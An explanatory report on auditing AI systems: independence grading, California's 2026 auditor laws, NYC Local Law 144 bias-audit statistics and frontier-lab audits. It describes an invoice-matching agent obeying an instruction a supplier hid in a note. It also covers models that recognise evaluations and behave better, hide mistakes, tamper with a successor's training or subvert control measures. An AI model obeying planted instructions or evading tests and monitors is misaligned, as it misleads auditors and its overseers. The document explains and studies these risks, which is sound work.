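An auditor and auditee with no financial tie can still fail together if both rely on the same AI model. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. Auditors would publish all three grades, and the lowest would be the overall grade.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
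|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate: which AI components the two share | Same model, tools and safeguards | Different model version, some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared component that learned from data, and a separate route to the data |
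| Evidence: who could have altered the records | The system's own account | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | Signed logs with outside witnesses, so that later changes show | Records from protected hardware that can prove which code produced them |

Their example is an AI agent that matches a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. A supplier hides an instruction in a note telling the agent not to flag a mismatch, and the agent follows it. The internal audit team then has a second agent redo the matching. But the second agent runs on the same model family and reads the same note, so it is likely to follow the instruction too, and a second clean result would add little assurance.

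The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the auditee's agent and the auditor's agent each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ:

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Two agents that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if the misses coincide perfectly, in which case the second agent adds nothing. Adding more agents of the same kind does not help much, because a panel of *n* reviewers is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, no panel is equivalent to more than two independent reviewers. Switching vendors helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about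 0.44. For checks that reduce to fixed rules, they therefore recommend an ordinary program that anyone can rerun.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare two audits in a mathematical model. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the auditee missed, on the kinds of fault it handles worst. An in-house team with different AI systems and attested records finds and reports 51.6%. Both figures follow from assumed inputs, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that neither is a measurement. In the model, the outside firm's AI catches 9.9% of the missed faults and the firm reports 90% of those, while the in-house AI catches 85.9% and the team reports 60%. A less favourable assumption about the in-house AI lowers the team's figure to 30.6%.

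The outside firm's 90% looks high compared with the Gujarat results, where auditors whom the plants hired and paid reported about a third as many breaches as the rechecks found. A lower rate would make the outside firm look even worse, but nobody has measured the in-house team's 60% either, and an employer has more power over its staff than a client has over a firm. The model therefore does not establish that in-house teams are better, though it gives a benefits office good reason to ask an audit firm which AI models it used and on which records.

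The overall grade can also mislead. In the model, the in-house team (grade 1) outperforms an audit that scores 2 on every axis, the proposed minimum for high-risk systems. Anyone choosing between audits would need to read the grades on all three axes.

### The 2026 state laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both let audited companies continue to choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 creates the official status of "independent verification organisation" for outside bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its status. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates but may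 not accept payment that depends on the result. They must report every year on changes in their funding that are relevant to their independence.

No company has to hire an auditor. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early draft of the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the legislature dropped that provision.

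AB 1405 governs a wider group. From 1 January 2029, only people who have registered with the state may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires applicants to pay a fee and describe their services, procedures and qualifications, but they need not pass any test of competence. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must obey several rules on independence:

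- They may not audit their own work, or audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
- Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.

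Auditors may accept a job from the organization they audited the day after finishing the audit, although earlier drafts of the law required a 12-month wait. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules automatically meet the law's independence standards.

Neither law requires that auditors be randomly assigned, paid from a common fund, rechecked or paid for accuracy. Their safeguards resemble those Gujarat had when its auditors were inventing pollution readings. However, AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards, so the rules could become stricter before 2029.

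Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible and, if the commission recommends one, whether the state could license those organisations. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The original bill would have created the licence directly, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Illinois, by contrast, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo yearly audits.

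### Arguments over licensing

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai argues for rules about who may assess AI systems. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and has an obvious interest in such rules, but her argument is reasonable. The accord that the White House and several AI companies agreed on in September 2026 calls for outside assessments of safeguards but does not define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different rigour. If auditors were licensed, a buyer such as a benefits office, which cannot judge an auditor's expertise, would at least know that someone had checked it.

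The state can also revoke a licence, which gives a dishonest auditor more to lose. But the Gujarat regulator could already decertify auditors, and false reports were still routine. A licensing agency that doesn't recheck auditors' work will seldom know which licences to revoke.

Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, and warned that a register would "breed distrust". Under the enacted law, auditors are to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which partly supports her point.

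Others worry about capture, in which the organisations under review come to control the reviewers. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. The engineers know the technology, but they will help to shape the rules for the auditors who examine their employers. If government does the work instead, the reviewers may still lack independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal centre that tests AI systems were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department.

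Licensing could also exclude people who investigate AI companies without an invitation. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and it covers audits of internal controls. A journalist who tests a chatbot from outside for her own article probably falls outside the law on both counts, but a university team that inspects a company's compliance procedures for a consumer group probably has to register. The team might struggle to pay the fee. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier draft would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover that sum and 100 auditors registered, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could pay far more easily than a university laboratory.

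### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Strict independence rules also shrink an already small pool of experts. Many of the people who can evaluate the most capable models have worked at the companies that build them, or know people who work there. Many also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

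METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, became the main target of criticism in September 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for being close to effective altruism and to the companies they would be checking. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies.

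Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the charge to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He argues that, with a few exceptions, its members grew with effective altruist funding and exchange staff with one another and with industry. His sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the forum's own independence standard, AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. He imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation group, and receives a lucrative job offer from her during an evaluation.

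Those on the other side mostly dispute how much these ties matter, not whether they exist. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that former company employees were well suited to judging what models can do. METR has disclosed some of the ties itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR with candour but argues that, under the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

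METR refuses company money, which removes the incentive that distorted audits in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants for fees. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and friendships and career prospects may still influence its evaluators. The likely direction of any bias is unclear. Friends inside a company might make an evaluator lenient, while a conviction that AI could cause a catastrophe might make the same evaluator severe. The critics have documented connections, but they have no equivalent of the Gujarat rechecks to show that METR's findings are too lenient or too severe.

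Anthropic itself has proposed a legal test of independence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the individual reviewers would have to be free of "major conflicts of interest". The developer would still engage the evaluator, and people would argue over what counts as "major". AB 1405 is clear about former employees. A registered auditor could hire someone from Anthropic but could not, for 12 months, assign that person to audit work they had been materially responsible for. The bill covers marriages, friendships and shared offices only through a general test of what would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity.

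## A bias audit of a hiring tool, step by step

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023 and was the first jurisdiction to order such audits of commercial systems. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law.

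Suppose an insurer in Manhattan rents software that reads résumés and recommends which applicants recruiters should interview for jobs handling claims.

### Which tools count and who arranges the audit

The insurer first has to decide whether the law applies to it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. That output must also carry a certain weight in the decision. A tool counts only if recruiters do one of the following:

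- rely on its output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion they reached in another way

If the insurer's recruiters give the recommendation the same weight as a written test, the law does not cover the tool. The law does cover early-stage screening, even if a person makes the final choice, but not software that only searches for possible candidates and invites them to apply. The job must also have a link to an office in the city.

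The employer must have the tool audited. The vendor does not have to, according to the department's frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but it may commission an audit and share it with its customers. The department does not approve auditors. An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. As in Gujarat, though, the companies being audited can choose the auditor.

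### The data

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants. The insurer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Those employers can have been hiring for different kinds of jobs.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must include the reason and the source of the test data. The department has not defined statistical significance or set standards for test data. It also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's sex or race. The auditor leaves people who have not stated them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were.

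### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the insurer's records look like this:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
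| Women | 500 | 80 | 16% | 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and then for the 14 combinations of those categories with sex. A full audit therefore contains 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and selection rate.

The department's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which only one ratio is below 0.8, the 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The group is also small enough that an auditor may omit its ratio.

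The example's tables give inconsistent figures for Hispanic applicants. One table shows 204 selected out of 408, while the rows for Hispanic men and women in another add up to 172 out of 395. The impact ratio is 0.97 using the first figures and 0.84 using the second.

### What a ratio of 0.80 proves

The usual yardstick is the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidelines on discrimination in hiring. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The insurer's ratio of 0.80 is exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had selected 79 women rather than 80, the ratio would have been 0.79.

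The insurer's ratio also depends on which 1,500 people happened to apply. The usual way to estimate that uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√[(1 − 0.16)/80 + (1 − 0.20)/200] = √0.0145 ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−1.96 × 0.12) to 0.80 × e^(1.96 × 0.12), or roughly 0.63 to 1.01. The interval just includes 1, so chance alone could plausibly explain the gap. But it also includes 0.63, at which women would get through at less than two-thirds of the men's rate, so the upper end alone is not evidence of fairness. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.86, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The ratio would be 0.80 in both cases, and the law does not require the auditor to publish an interval with it.

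Even a precise ratio would not explain the gap. The tool might be marking women down for career breaks, or more of the men might have handled claims before. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Selection rates don't show this, because they contain no information about who could do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to produce a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, even though it would measure nothing the job requires.

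### What the insurer must publish and tell applicants

Before using the tool, the insurer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants of unknown sex or race, and the size, rate and ratio for each group. The insurer must also state when it began using the tool, and keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

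At least ten business days before using such a tool, the insurer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation, such as an adjustment for a disability. The rule doesn't require the insurer to offer an alternative, however, so an applicant who objects to the tool may have to apply elsewhere.

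Local Law 144 does not require the insurer to act on the results. The insurer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department handles only missing audits and notices, and passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool calculates a "scoring rate" for each group, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group. An early draft of the rule compared average scores instead.

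Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that both measures can miss bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits. In one of their examples, the weaker half of each group scores around 30 out of 100, while the stronger half scores around 70 in group A and 80 in group B. Despite this gap, the official ratio is close to 1 because about half of each group is above the overall median.

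Now suppose the employer interviews only people who score above 75. If the stronger candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 79 in every 1,000 members of group A qualify, compared with about 421 in group B. The impact ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.19. The audit compares the groups near the middle of the scale, but the whole difference between them is at the top, where employers with many applicants make their selections.

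Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50. They checked each model for bias by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the company's cut-off led to different conclusions about whether some group's ratio fell below 0.8, and in three of those four, the median missed the low ratio. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. The official measure, which uses the median, usually agreed with the company's practice, but this cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the two should rarely differ much, so a more selective employer would have more reason to worry about a mismatch.

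The researchers propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other measures the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Where an employer has a fixed cut-off, the researchers accept that the auditor should use it, and the rule could have required this.

### Why a missing report need not be a breach

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

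Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also drew the sample from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they already knew about, so the 5% who had posted an audit may be too high an estimate for employers in general.

Wright and colleagues found no report online for 95% of these employers, but they could not tell whether any one of them was breaking the law. An employer with no report online may not use such a tool, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of it or because it has an audit and has decided not to publish it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company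 can tell whether a missing report is a breach.

The law's scope causes this problem. Two employers can use identical software when only one has to get it audited, because the law applies based on how much weight recruiters give the output. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said, perhaps correctly in every case, that the law did not apply to them.

There are signs that some employers concealed bad results. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study. According to Wright and colleagues, several audit providers told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine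 were below 0.8.

Employers have a motive for such selective publication, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, if the city ever imposes it. A company's lawyers may reasonably decide that risking the penalty is cheaper than publishing a low ratio.

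### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), looked for every audit that employers and vendors published from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had overwritten the first year's audit with the second. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

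Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine in 386, because the two studies counted different things. An audit can contain up to 23 ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in Gerchick and colleagues' count, so a small share of low ratios can put half of all audits in it. Their sample also ran a year longer. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

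Some of those low ratios are probably due to chance, because the rule compares every group with whichever group did best. If a tool gives every applicant the same 20% chance and an audit compares 14 groups of 50 people, the tool will select about 10 people from a typical group but about 15 from the luckiest one. The typical group then has a ratio of 0.67, even though the tool treats everyone alike. So the 53% figure does not mean that half of the audits covered a biased tool.

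Missing data can hide a disparity as well. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

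*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose 300 more people applied to the insurer without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 80/800, or 10%, and their ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. If the tool selected every one, the ratio would be about 2.4. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

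Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. In at least one case the test data consisted of scores from a random-number generator, and in another the test data produced the same selection rate for every group, so the results did not show how the tool treats real applicants.

Historical data can mislead too, if it comes from several employers. Consider two invented companies that use the same tool:

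| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Company 2 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 90 of 500 (18%) | 126 of 500 (25%) | 1.40 |

Each company selects women at 60% of the men's rate, but the tool appears to favour women in the pooled figures because most of the women applied to the company that selects a larger share of all applicants. An employer may lawfully post pooled figures like these. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit, and reports from four employers seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

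Better auditors could have avoided some of these faults. More than half the audits, for example, reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. But an auditor who follows the rule exactly can still pool data from dissimilar employers, test at the wrong cut-off and ignore age and disability, which the law does not cover. According to Groves and colleagues (summarised by Gerchick and colleagues), industry lobbying helped keep such characteristics out of the law and shape its definition of a covered tool. Interviews in the same study also showed that auditors had serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed, and the law does not specify how much access they must have.

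### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

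The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department's reviewers had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available.

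The 17 cases are only possible breaches, since nobody has ruled on them. Still, the comparison resembles the rechecks in Gujarat in that a second team examined the same material and found far more. It covers only companies that had published something, so it leaves out the employers about whom least is known.

Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, and it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to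 set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller's staff had identified.

The second refusal matters most because applicants are poorly placed to complain. They seldom know that a tool has scored them, and they cannot know how much weight the recruiter gave the score. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to start investigations itself, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had that power and rarely used it.

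The department got a new commissioner in January 2026, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. A client alert from April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), mentions alleged discrimination by AI among the new issues on the department's agenda. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. By then, WilmerHale was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. These changes in capacity and priorities do not yet show that anyone is checking bias audits more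 carefully.

### The case for a narrow mandate

Stronger enforcement would not solve the problems with the law's scope and its measure, which each need a separate fix. If the insurer's recruiters give the tool's recommendation no more weight than a written test, the law does not cover the tool and an inspector has nothing to enforce. Even if the insurer publishes a flawless audit based on the median, the figures may not show a large gap at the cut-off it actually uses.

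Wright and colleagues nevertheless see the law as a first step. They think its most likely benefit comes before publication, when an employer has to find out what its software does, record the outcomes and ask whether it needs the tool. One employer told them that the law had led it to stop using such tools for jobs in New York. This is a single case, and the researchers point out that nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replace a tool discriminate less. The law does not require employers to publish selection rates for human decisions, so an applicant who reads a ratio of 0.80 cannot tell whether human decisions would be worse.

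The mandate has also created new audit work and public data. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms conducting audits under it, and they have turned the published results into an open dataset. Simple statistics made the dataset possible, because anyone can recalculate a selection rate and compare it with another company's. A broader audit that relied on the auditor's judgement would have been harder for outsiders to check. Most of the faults described here are known because the law forced some employers to publish numbers.

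But there is also a risk of false reassurance. When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist. The law has never required this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants.

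Several proposed changes would repair the mandate while keeping it narrow. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose, so any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove most of the ambiguity about missing reports. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register each audit with the city before using the tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. They would also have auditors report results across the whole range of scores, show how much missing data could change each ratio, and publish selection rates for applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Employers already have most of the information needed for these calculations.

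A narrow mandate like Local Law 144 also depends on other laws to give its numbers consequences. Here that is the law on disparate impact, which forbids practices that disadvantage one group and aren't necessary for the job, even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking that protection at the federal level. If federal agencies stop pursuing such cases, employers will have less reason to hide or correct a low ratio. The city's human rights law and private lawsuits would remain, but a rejected applicant would first have to find the audit.

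## Auditing the companies that build the most capable models

No statistic like New York's selection rates exists for the gravest risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore has to judge a whole argument about safety, and much of the evidence for it is confidential.

Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true, then judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

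### Why the audit covers the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a company's own staff may use a model long before the public can. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. The problem that led to the break-in at Hugging Face also arose well before outsiders usually test.

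The risk a model poses inside a company also depends on the safeguards around it. Two developers running identical models could face very different risks if one monitors every place where staff use the model and the other monitors half of them. An auditor therefore needs to know what the monitors cover and how staff respond to alarms.

METR tried an audit of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start operating without permission. The assessment covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March. METR plans to repeat it periodically whether or not a company is about to release anything, which suits internal use because internal use has no launch date.

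A company's safety decisions are harder to test than its models. Suppose a company's researchers find that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes, and managers release it anyway. The test results alone would not show whether anyone considered the warning. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff.

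An auditor can also become a security weak point. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Still, a developer that shares its secrets with an evaluator gives attackers a second target, which strengthens the case for on-site work.

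### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent months inside a company and one who only read what the company sent can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems over a limited period, relying heavily on information from the company | All frontier developers, as a baseline |
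| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company | The developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet, because it is not feasible |

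In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. By their account, then, no audit available at the time could rule out that a developer was deceiving its auditor in some important way.

A higher assurance level does not make a finding valid for longer, because systems change after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would monitor for changes between reviews.

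Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. However, they also suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and if it also repeated some of the auditors' work, it would be the closest equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat.

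### When a model or a company recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI company could cheat similarly, by giving evaluators a better-behaved version of its model or by choosing which records they see. The model itself could also pick up signs of a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's case that its models pose little danger, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

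A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of real tasks. It recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. The auditor will then see misbehaviour in only *q*(1 − *r*) of the tests, and the 95% upper bound after *n* clean tests becomes:

*q* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

If the model never recognises a test, 300 clean results put the upper bound at about 1%, as they did for the fraud tool. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises 99 in 100, the bound reaches 100%, so the auditor has learned nothing from the results. An auditor who does not know *r* cannot tell which case applies.

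Evaluators are looking for evidence outside staged tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot at OpenAI in which Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Apollo's staff will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether it would show up in a model's written reasoning.

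Records of a model's real work inside the company are the closest counterpart to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. They are incomplete evidence, because a model may also behave well there if it picks up signs of monitoring. But a model has more trouble telling a real task from a test when the task is real.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first sabotage risk report as a pilot exercise in October 2025, along with an independent review by METR. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

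The August report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight claims, which between them give a reader three kinds of reason to accept the rating:

- **Limited ability.** The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
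- **Limited inclination.** Severe misalignment that runs through everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- **Safeguards.** If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably stop it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

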